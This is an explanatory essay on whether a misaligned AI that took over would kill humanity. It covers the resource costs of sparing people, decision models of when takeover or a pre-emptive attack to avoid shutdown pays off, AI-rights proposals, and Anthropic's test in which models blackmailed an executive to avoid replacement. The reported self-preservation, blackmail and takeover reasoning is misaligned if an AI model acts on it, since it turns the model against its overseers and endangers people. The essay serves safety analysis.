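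An AI would lose about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies it could reach for each year it waited. This fraction is nearly the same for slower spacecraft. At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, but the distance it could reach would also shrink a tenth as fast, so the fraction lost each year would not change. However, spacecraft slower than about 0.2% of the speed of light might never escape the Milky Way, in which case an AI with nothing faster would lose no other galaxies by waiting.

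EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* gets a similar figure from a much rougher argument. The cosmos has existed for about 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year.

The table below converts Greenblatt's estimates using Ord's figure. The last column applies the same share to the world's yearly income, following Christiano's comparison of a trillionth of humanity's resources to $100 a year.

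| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Same share of the world's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | $20,000 |
| People in shelters | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | $1,700 |
| Brain scans only | 2 days | 1 in a trillion | $100 |

The bottom row is the least reliable. It is calculated backwards from Greenblatt's trillionth, and two days is very little time to scan everyone on Earth. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt said the delays for scanning and for sheltering seemed comparable, because the AI would have to round people up in both cases. He thought keeping people physically alive might take anywhere from the same amount of resources to a thousand times as much.

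Lost sunlight hardly matters by comparison. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at 10²¹ or more, so an AI that gave up the Sun forever would lose at most one part in 10²¹. It would lose as much by starting less than a thousandth of a second late. Yudkowsky's $77 stood for Earth's small share of the light from a single star, but an AI that expects to own billions of galaxies could give people the whole star and lose almost nothing, unless it particularly wants resources close to Earth.

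An AI might have its own reasons to wait. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion, or makes the spacecraft faster by the same proportion. Waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies. If an AI planned to spend a year testing its spacecraft anyway, and could move people into shelters meanwhile, sparing them might not delay it.

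These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and without accelerating expansion the figures would have to change.

### Why a tiny preference could decide the outcome

Christiano argues that if sparing people takes so few resources, what matters most is whether the AI has any preference about them at all. Suppose an AI values everything it could do with the resources of the reachable universe at 1, and values human survival at *w*. If shelters for humans would take one part in 60 billion of those resources, the AI builds them whenever *w* is larger than that fraction. A *w* of one billionth is 60 times that threshold.

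The same arithmetic applies if the AI dislikes people. An AI with even a slight preference that humans not exist, one part in a billion, would kill them even if it didn't need their land or energy. Christiano therefore thinks the resource motive matters only for an AI that is almost exactly indifferent to people. He considers such an AI possible, but less likely to be what kills us than a war between AIs, a weak AI that kills people during its takeover, or an AI with some other goal that people cannot survive.

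He has several reasons to expect an AI to have a small preference for sparing humanity. Human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things like preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist. Humans also care a little about weaker creatures, and they are our only example of minds this capable. Preferences seem to form messily, so a mind with many of them has many chances to end up with one that favours people. Caring enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on people would also handicap a mind so little that evolution or training would hardly select against it.

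Yudkowsky thinks human kindness has many accidental causes. Our ancestors traded favours, lived among allies, and used empathy to predict what other people would do. Christiano replies that a list of ten accidents makes kindness look less unusual, because other minds will have accidents of their own. AI systems learn from text by people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. He accepts, however, that evolution shaped human feelings before we were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit us, whereas developers go on training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

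Christiano says he could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care a little, but not 10%. A single example doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion. Caring a little also may not be enough, since people spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals but far more on raising and killing them for food. Christiano answers that people kill cows because they get something they want from it, and wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small benefit. This is fair, but it means a slight concern for people is reassuring only if the AI wants nothing else that conflicts with keeping them alive.

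### Caring in proportion, or caring by a fixed amount

A trillionth of the reachable universe contains at least a billion stars. One critic of Greenblatt's argument says that an AI could care slightly about people and still prefer the stars. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend all your fruit money on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples.

How much this matters depends on how the AI weighs human lives against stars. A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and what it could do with one star as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader thinks such an AI would slow down its industry to keep people alive, because 8 million stars are a small part of the universe. But by Ord's figures, at least 6,000 stars pass out of reach every second, so the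 AI would lose 8 million of them in about 20 minutes. It would therefore accept a ten-minute delay to save everyone, but not a month-long one.

A month's delay loses at least 17 billion stars, about two for every person alive. An AI that values each person as much as one star would therefore refuse to wait, even though it cares about each of us enough to give up a star that could power a civilisation.

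Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to devote a small share of its resources to people, however much it has. He thinks people often care in this way, and that few, even among those who try to do the most good overall, would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI whose goals concern only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the matter people are made of.

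His critic doubts that proportional caring is natural for an AI trained by rewarding results. There is little evidence either way, because today's systems have never had to choose between people and a galaxy, and what they say they would choose would not reveal much about what they would do.

### Something that only resembles us

Another objection, from Yudkowsky and Soares in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (from If Anyone Builds It), is that an AI could have a preference that sounds like caring about people without wanting existing people to live well. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for every idea it meets in training, and suspect that doing so is a human habit connected with peer pressure. But they suppose for the sake of argument that it ends up with millions of preferences, including a small one for "free people getting what they want".

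That preference would not act alone. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the larvae that eat other animals alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably have changes to make too. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe many ways to give people what they want that would turn out badly:

- The AI grants every wish, and humanity is gone the first time someone wishes for that.
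- It satisfies people's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love.
- It enforces the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts every animal as a person and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones.
- It puts everyone's scanned brain into a simulated world, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

They offer these as examples, not predictions. They argue that hardly any of the many possible kinds of slight concern would lead to a future people would choose.

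Soares adds that an AI may not give people even a trillionth of its resources if it can get something it likes better by using those resources slightly differently. He says he might spend $5 to give fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI might prefer to make new beings that had more of whatever it liked about us. Another participant in the discussion thinks an idea such as "the wishes of existing people" would change beyond recognition as an AI thought about it, much as people who stopped believing in sky gods also stopped worrying about what the gods wanted.

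Christiano thinks this misdescribes ordinary kindness. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. You don't need a perfect theory of what is good for them to notice that they would rather not die. Soares worries more about creatures who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at first, like a teenager who can act permanently on a half-formed philosophy.

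This objection is much stronger against the hope of a good future than against the hope that people survive, because in most of the cases on the list somebody is still alive, at least at first. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and change them instead of killing them. Some of these cases count as death under Greenblatt's definition, which includes changes that a person did not agree to and that leave them someone else entirely, and scans that the person would object to on reflection.

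### When a weak preference is too weak

The Redwood Research notes list three cases in which an AI might care slightly about people and let them die anyway.

An impatient AI would lose more by sparing humanity. Suppose it values outcomes 1% less for each year they are delayed, a yearly discount factor of 0.99. If sheltering people delayed everything it wants by a month, it would lose about 0.08% of the total value, or one part in 1,200. That is about 50 million times the loss from galaxies passing out of reach during that month. A preference for sparing humanity that made up one part in a billion of the AI's values would be too weak to outweigh this loss. To lose less than one part in a million by waiting a month, the AI would need a yearly discount factor of about 0.99999.

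Patience makes an AI that lives by taxing people more likely to replace them with machines. But if the AI also cares a little about people, patience makes it easy to wait while it moves them somewhere safe. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. If the takeover would take years, an impatient AI gains less from it and has more reason to accept a deal with humans that benefits it sooner.

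The second case is a race among several AIs. AIs as a group lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but it can ruin the one that waits. Suppose two AIs are equally strong, and each doubles its industry every year. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, it falls about 6% behind. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their industry, the share of the AI that paused drops from 50% to about 48.6%. That loss is nearly a billion times larger than the loss from a month's delay without a rival. If the stronger AI defeats the weaker one instead, the AI that paused could lose everything.

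Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI is likely to gain a decisive lead quickly. Competing AIs could also all agree to slow down. Each would then keep its position relative to the others, and together they would lose only the one part in 60 billion. They would need a way to check for cheating, which might be easier for AIs than for governments if the AIs could inspect one another's programs.

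Competition could also eliminate AIs' concern for people before it had any effect. If AIs keep building new AIs, those that use no resources on humans might spread faster. One reply is that an AI that cared a little about people could foresee this, behave as ruthlessly as its rivals until it was secure, and then act on its concern. It would still care about people at that point, but too late to save them if the oceans had already boiled.

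In the third case, an AI has a slight wish to spare people but never acts on it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out very small wishes unrelated to their other work. You might gladly give a few cents to preserve some rare moss, but you will probably never find out where to send them. Greenblatt thinks it is plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect people in this way. An AI already planning industry on the scale of a planet could probably include shelters for people more easily than a person could look after some moss.

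The critic who disputed Greenblatt about the peaches also questions whether a slight preference would survive a long project. An AI might choose to save people if it had to decide only once, but a project with a thousand stages gives it a thousand chances to do something it likes better. With a 99% chance of continuing at each stage, it would finish fewer than one in 20,000 such projects. This argument is less convincing for a superintelligence than for a person, because a superintelligence could hand the whole job to a separate system and not think about it again.

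### Payment from somewhere else

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them if somebody else would give it something in return. In the simplest version, an AI that spread through space might eventually meet an alien civilisation that cared about humans, and sell it living people or stored brain scans. Soares and Yudkowsky both think this is possible. But scans would be enough for many of these deals, and the AI could store them for billions of years before anyone wanted them. Soares expects most versions to involve something that ordinary people would call death.

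A stranger version relies on what researchers call acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would want, and each does its part because it expects the other to do the same. For example, another civilisation might build an AI that does what it wants. That civilisation could then simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have just defeated their creators, and reward the ones that let their creators live. A real AI that had just taken over would not know for certain whether it was in one of these simulations.

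Even a small chance of a relatively small reward can be enough to justify a delay. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a test, and that passing would be worth as much to it as a thousandth of the reachable universe. The expected reward is then a billionth of the reachable universe, which is 60 times what the AI would lose by delaying for a month.

The main objection is that simulators or aliens would have to want to use their resources to secure our survival. They could use them for any number of other things, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why they would choose our survival over, say, giant gold obelisks. The reader who imagined an AI counting deaths and stars thinks that a good many aliens would need an unusually specific concern: sadness that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion happy beings existed elsewhere. He puts the chance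 that aliens would give an AI a reason to spare us at 5 to 10%, and the chance that successful humans elsewhere would do so at 1%.

Humans elsewhere, perhaps in other branches of a quantum universe, could compensate an AI for sparing humanity only if they had kept control of their own AIs. The harder it is to keep control, the fewer civilisations could do this. Greenblatt thinks it is enough if a tiny fraction of all powerful beings use a modest share of their resources for such rescues. He also admits that the AI would have to find these arguments persuasive, and it isn't obvious that it would.

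This is the least testable part of the case for survival, but much of the case depends on it. When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from trade and how much from the AI's own kindness, Greenblatt guessed 60% trade and 40% kindness, and said he was unsure.

### Greenblatt's estimate, cause by cause

Greenblatt's overall guess is that, if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive at the time will die on average, and there is about a 25% chance of human extinction. By extinction he means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He considers three causes.

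For deaths from industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, from kindness or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that impatience, a race or neglect makes a small motive useless, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is strong enough. He adjusts this slightly upwards because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, at the level of a thousandth or above, and because some AIs might not want rapid growth at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

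The other two causes are an AI actively wanting people dead or changed into something else, and killing during the takeover itself, which can help an AI win a conflict. He thinks an active wish to kill is unlikely, though it could arise because people appear so often in an AI's training.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die |
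| The AI wants people dead or transformed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The takeover figures apply only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

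The result depends most on the first number in the chain, the chance that the AI has a small motive to spare humans. In another reply, Greenblatt put the chance that the AI itself would be slightly kind at roughly 50%, and later said it was higher. If trade contributed nothing and the chance of a small motive were 50% instead of 85%, the motive would exist and be strong enough only about 40% of the time. The reader who doubts the aliens puts the total chance of any small motive at 10 to 15% at most. At 15%, industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity in nearly 90% of cases. If three in five of those cases still ended in extinction, as in Greenblatt's figures, the chance of extinction from this cause alone would rise from 15% to more than 50%.

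### Almost everyone or almost no one

Another critic of the notes expects a more extreme outcome, giving a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

The critic also says that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That fits the other figures only if the 63% consists of futures without a takeover and the remaining 37% consists of takeovers. Of these takeovers, 29 in 37 would kill nearly everyone, and if the other 8 killed half of humanity on average, the expected share of deaths would be 89%. If the 63% included peaceful takeovers, the expected share would have to be lower. Greenblatt's 50% also covers only takeovers, so it should be compared with the 89%.

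Four arguments support this view. First, people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or decide to exterminate them. Second, societies under attack tend to hold together until a defence fails. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it is beaten. Third, the critic compares the range of possible outcomes to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Fourth, today's AI systems often defy people while behaving irrationally, so a dangerous AI might never carefully compare human lives with distant galaxies.

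The last argument is the most damaging to Greenblatt's approach, because his estimates of delay matter only to an AI that acts on such comparisons. But an irrational AI could also be much worse at taking over. The argument about resistance is weaker. If an AI has already taken effectively all power, even desperate people need not be dangerous, and the AI could move them into shelters against their will. The plane-crash comparison fits poorly because a crash hits everyone on board at once, while a takeover could involve a war in only some countries or a disease that many people survived. Either could easily kill a third of humanity.

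All of these percentages are personal judgments. No AI takeover has happened, and none of the figures comes from an experiment on how an AI chooses between people and resources on this scale. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He doesn't think the exact figure should change what anyone does, since 25% of humanity dying would be reason enough to prevent a takeover. He and the critic agree that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would be very likely to kill them. They disagree mostly about how often an AI would have such a motive and whether it would be enough.

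## Attacking first to prevent shutdown or a rival AI

An AI that needed nothing from the Earth might still attack people pre-emptively, to stop them from switching it off or building a rival AI. Being switched off would end its work on its goal, and a rival with a different goal would compete with it.

The threat of a rival lasts longer than the threat of shutdown. People can build a rival as long as they have chips and know how to train a model, even if they can no longer reach the first AI's computers to switch it off. An AI that had copied itself to machines in space might be safe from shutdown but still threatened by a rival that people built later.

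### What safety from shutdown is worth

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint from January, calculates when a self-interested AI would do better by taking over than by complying. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns a reward r for every step in which it works. If it complies, there is a fixed chance p in each step that people switch it off for good, after which it earns nothing. If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost C and earns nothing else in that step. It then collects r in every later step, with no further risk of shutdown. With a discount factor of γ, the two choices are worth:

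- complying: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- taking over: γr/(1 − γ) − C

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. Complying is worth 50.25r, and taking over is worth 99r minus the reward lost in doing so. The AI does better by taking over if it loses less than 48.75r, or about 49 steps' worth of reward. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the AI has about an even chance of still running after 69 steps.

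The result depends heavily on the AI's patience and the chance of shutdown. Saklakov calculated the top and bottom rows of this table, and the rows between them are new calculations using the same formulas.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Complying is worth | A free takeover is worth | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25r | 99r | 48.75r |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91r | 99r | 8r |
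| 0.99 | 10% | 9.2r | 99r | 89.8r |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17r | 9r | none |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26r | 9r | 3.74r |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, even a free takeover isn't worthwhile for the AI. Running forever with no risk of shutdown would be worth 10r, and the risk lowers that by only 0.83r. Removing the risk means giving up one step's reward, r, which is a larger loss. At a 1% risk, a free takeover is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.91.

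The preprint doesn't specify the length of a step. If a step is a day, a 1% risk per step means the AI will probably be switched off within ten weeks, and a discount factor of 0.99 means it values a reward a year away at less than 3% of its full value. If a step is a year, the same numbers describe a patient AI that people will probably leave running for decades. The model is therefore more useful for showing what makes an attack more attractive than for predicting whether a real AI would attack.

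In this model, nervous people can make an AI more dangerous. Suppose a takeover would reduce the AI's reward by 20r and the discount factor is 0.99. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per step, the AI complies, because safety from shutdown is worth only 8r to it. If people become suspicious and raise the chance to 1%, safety is worth 48.75r and the AI attacks. Saklakov argues that people who know the AI would gain or break even by taking over also have a reason to act first and shut it down, so peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting.

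That conclusion gives people only the options of trusting the AI or shutting it down, but they could also try to make an attack less attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI no longer gains from even a takeover that uses up no resources once the chance of shutdown is below about one in 9,800 per step. For this to work, the AI would have to believe that people would almost never use the off-switch, and an off-switch used that rarely gives little protection against an AI that is going wrong.

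### When a takeover can fail

The model's most serious weakness is its assumption that a takeover always succeeds. An AI that tried and failed would almost certainly be shut down at once. In the main example, complying is worth 50.25r and a successful takeover is worth 99r, so a takeover would need a better than 51% chance of success to be worth attempting, even if the attempt itself didn't reduce the AI's payoff. If the attempt reduced the payoff by 20r whether or not it succeeded, it would need a better than 71% chance. At a shutdown risk of 0.1% per step, it would need about a 92% chance even without that reduction.

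People are therefore safest from a pre-emptive attack when they rarely shut the AI down but would probably defeat it if it attacked. Those aims can conflict. A better off-switch lowers the AI's chance of winning, but if people also use it more readily, the AI has more to gain by winning.

An AI that expects to become stronger can also comply for now and attack later. Saklakov finds that an AI should attack either immediately or never, but notes that this depends on its chances of success not improving. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of success today and will have a 90% chance in ten steps. Attacking today is worth about 40r and complying forever is worth 50r, but complying for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82r, so its best plan is to wait.

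The model also assumes that the AI is perfectly safe once it has taken over. But an AI that couldn't yet repair its own machines might still break down. If the chance of that were 0.5% in every step after the takeover, the most the AI would give up to take over would fall from 48.75r to about 16r. If the chance were 1%, the AI would gain nothing by taking over.

Another assumption is that shutdown is worth nothing to the AI. But an agent that cares only about its goal doesn't need to keep running if something else carries on the work. If people replaced it with a system that would achieve half as much for its goal in each step, it would give up at most about 24r to avoid being replaced. It would have no reason to resist a replacement that would do the work just as well.

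These cases count against the preprint's more sweeping claim that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to take over. Saklakov bases this claim on the theorem by Turner and colleagues that most reward functions favour staying switched on. That theorem doesn't show that staying on is worth fighting for, and the preprint's own formulas include AIs that would not take over even if they would lose nothing by it.

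A takeover in this model also doesn't have to kill anyone. The AI's reason to disable its off-switch is a reason for mass killing only if disarming people would not be enough.

### The next AI people build

An AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares this with two other ways of dealing with the threat. The AI could make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand the rival, or it could watch everybody closely enough to stop them from building one, even while they tried to deceive the AI. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than either, and asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear.

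A commenter on the essay replies that a ruling AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. These police would need only slightly more resources than the people they watched. The AI would not have to invent anything for them, because its whole society would already run on secure computers and robots.

Rough arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose each person has ten guards, and each guard uses 1,000 watts, ten times as much as a human body. Guarding eight billion people would take 8 × 10¹³ watts. That is about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output, a tiny share of the power available to an AI with collectors all around the Sun.

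But that is four times the energy the whole world uses today, and an AI that had just taken over could not supply it. If every guard needed a robot body, factories making 10 million robots a year would take 8,000 years to build them. The policing reply is therefore much weaker for an AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity. Such an AI might also be unable to tell whether its watchers had missed something, and a rival AI that people finished in secret might be as strong as it was.

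Christiano thinks a weak AI might threaten people into giving in, or kill them because it couldn't be sure they were harmless while alive. The danger may therefore be greatest when an AI is strong enough to defeat people but not yet to ignore them.

Even a weak AI might not need to watch everyone to hold back a rival, though. Training a leading AI model takes large, hard-to-hide data centres full of advanced chips. An AI that controlled those data centres and the few factories that make the chips could delay a rival for years. Better training methods might gradually make it possible to train a rival on smaller computers, but by then the AI would have had time to become more powerful.

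While the AI still depended on human engineers for its chips, its best defence against a rival might be to take control of a few companies and governments. Once it could make its own chips, it could attack human chip factories without harming itself, but it would also be better able to post guards.

The reply is weaker over very long periods. If people under guard had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of secretly building a rival AI, they would almost certainly succeed at some point in the five billion years before the Sun dies. How much this matters depends on what the rival could do. An AI with a trillion times as much computing power could probably defeat it, although nobody has seen a contest between minds that unequal. Soares's argument also doesn't require people to be a large threat, only that the AI is completely indifferent to them and that guarding them takes more resources than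 killing them.

Killing people would not stop rival AIs that already existed. If several companies had built superintelligent AIs by the time one AI took over, the other AIs would be a far more urgent problem for it than the people who built them.

### A prisoner's dilemma

People can also gain by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe how this could lead to a war that neither side wants. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher. They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it:

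| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only people attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both sides attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

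Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it to have other goals, or controlling it completely. Salib and Goldstein think companies will have good commercial reasons to do this. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%. The company benefits from replacing the AI, but if the AI fights back, most of the harm falls on everyone else.

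Each side has a reason to put the other permanently out of action, because half-measures would be dangerous. An AI that killed only the executive who had tried to shut it down would soon face a much larger group of people, including governments. People who disabled an AI only temporarily would have to expect it to defend itself better next time.

Legal penalties would do little to prevent such an attack, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving the AI something it would lose by attacking.

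The argument depends on payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose to illustrate the problem. If an AI would probably lose a war, attacking peaceful people might be worth only 2,500 to it, less than the 3,000 it gets from peace. It would then prefer to leave them alone as long as it trusted them not to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

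Even enemies who don't trust each other can often gain from a deal. In another of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect to get 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more than 40%. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% from war and people would expect 8%. A deal would still be possible, but people could keep at most 28%.

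Growing AI power makes such a deal hard to keep. If people expect the AI to be much stronger next year, they know it could then demand more, so they have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Sparta's fear of a rising Athens, which Thucydides thought had led Sparta into the Peloponnesian War.

### Rights that might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein think that promising not to switch the AI off would be too weak a solution on its own. They imagine an AI that has a right not to be deleted but still has to work for people nearly all the time. Its payoff is 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it rebels, while people get 3,500 from using its work. The AI therefore obeys, and both sides do better than in a war.

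This peace is possible if people start with 5,000, but not if they start with 3,999. They have to give up more than 1,000 to the AI to make obeying worthwhile. They also have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving it alone, and then it would attack. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything the AI gains from it comes out of what people could otherwise have taken. If they changed their minds later, the AI might no longer be able to resist.

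Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. An AI that needed computing power for its own goal could then get some in exchange for inventing a vaccine. Courts could enforce a deal of that size, but they couldn't enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, because there might be no courts left after a breach.

In the model, each side gains 3 from a deal, and they can make another deal afterwards. After 1,667 deals, each has gained slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack, so peaceful trade becomes better than war.

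This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but for many AIs no number of deals would be enough. If an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 per deal, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 300 to it today. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the AI would need either a discount factor above 0.9994 or a gain of more than 50 from each deal.

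Even a patient AI might gain more by attacking, because it could go on producing things with what it took. The model leaves this out, treating the 5,000 from an attack as a one-off prize while the gains from trade keep growing. If production after an attack brought in 4 units a round and trade brought in 3, the total from trade would never be larger, however patient the AI was. Salib and Goldstein accept that the protection ends when human work is no longer worth having, but expect comparative advantage to postpone this for a long time.

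Peace also requires trust, because a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too, even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack. If lasting trade were worth 10,000 to the AI, it would trade if it thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that people would too. If trade were worth only 5,100, it would need to be more than 90% sure. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could help by showing the AI that people intended to cooperate. They also argue that many small deals would build confidence.

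They support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment in Israel, people given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that trade can reduce hostility between groups of people, but weaker evidence about how AIs would behave, since they might be able to replace their trading partners altogether.

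### Rights, restrictions and off-switches

An AI with property could also use its income to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power, until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think this is a serious risk only for moderately powerful AIs, because people can control a weak AI anyway, and an overwhelmingly strong one can do what it likes with or without rights. But they say war with a moderately powerful AI would be almost certain without rights, so granting it rights could at worst delay the war.

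They recognise that delay can be harmful, because people might have had some chance of defeating the AI today and none after it had spent ten years growing rich. They would therefore not give AIs the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also require AIs to report their use of computing power and impose heavy penalties on any that tried to become uncontrollable. These rules might be difficult to enforce, because an AI clever enough to pose this threat might also be clever enough to evade them.

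They also suggest making a war less rewarding. People could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI much more than people, since most everyday computing doesn't need such chips. An off-switch that only sometimes worked could also help. In Saklakov's terms, these measures raise the cost of a takeover or lower its chance of success. They give an AI less reason to attack, but they also give it a reason to get its own chip factories and disable the switch first.

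Some people fear that giving AIs rights would make it impossible to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among them. Alexander and Simon reply that company-style rights don't raise this problem, because a state can dissolve a company. They think US law would still allow a reversible shutdown that stored the AI's memory and settings, even if the AI had stronger rights like those of a human. They compare this to quarantine or detention before a trial, and say permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

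Whether a shutdown is a pause or a deletion could matter to an AI as well as to a court. If every shutdown in the main example of Saklakov's model lasted ten steps and the AI then carried on as before, the same formulas show that the most it would give up to avoid shutdowns would fall from 48.75r to less than 8r. But the AI would have to believe that people would switch it back on with its goals unchanged, and they would be unlikely to do that if they had switched it off because of those goals.

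Company-style rights have the opposite weakness, because a state that can dissolve an AI at will leaves the AI with its main reason to fear people. Alexander and Simon therefore suspect that stronger rights might be necessary for peace when each side could destroy the other, although they don't propose giving such rights to any present system. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and says AIs should own their weights (the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves) and the computing resources they need to exist. People would be unable to take either away.

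One objection to that proposal is that a superintelligence might accept the bargain only for as long as it needed to. *Against Coercion* answers that AIs would have lasting reasons to keep the bargain, partly because it would protect them from one another. That protection is a good reason for AIs to want some kind of agreement, but it is less clear why they would include people once people could neither help nor harm them.

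Strong rights could also prevent people from finding out whether an AI was dangerous. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) points out that safety tests often put a system in a made-up situation to see how it reacts, which might violate its rights. The narrower rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would probably allow such tests, since they don't include a general right to privacy.

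### How present systems react to replacement

The best-known test of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It gave 16 leading models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model was instructed to promote American industry. It read in the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the model could send emails without approval.

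Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, so they were reacting to those conditions and not just using any secret they came across.

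Some models still turned to blackmail when the emails said that the replacement would have the same goal. Instrumental reasoning alone can't easily explain this, because the replacement would have carried on the work. The models may have been imitating the many stories about machines that fight shutdown, or they may have learned a general habit of resisting interference. Either could be dangerous in a powerful system, but neither would involve the careful weighing of advantages and disadvantages that Saklakov describes.

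The scenario was also highly artificial. The emails put the threat and the secret next to each other, and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, but in only about 6.5% of those in which it said it thought it was being tested. Anthropic said it had not seen this kind of behaviour in real use. The results therefore show that models can behave this way under pressure, but they do not measure how often models would do so in an ordinary office.

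Salib and Goldstein cite other experiments in which models deceived people when that helped with a goal they had been given, or hid their aims during safety tests. But they think today's systems are too weak for a real contest with humanity, though they published this a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Later tests, including some from 2026, have had mixed results. Some newer models rarely or never blackmail anyone in scenarios like Anthropic's, but models in other experiments have still interfered with attempts to shut them down. Developers may have trained the newer models not to blackmail, or the models may have become better at recognising a well-known test.

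## When punishing humans would serve a goal

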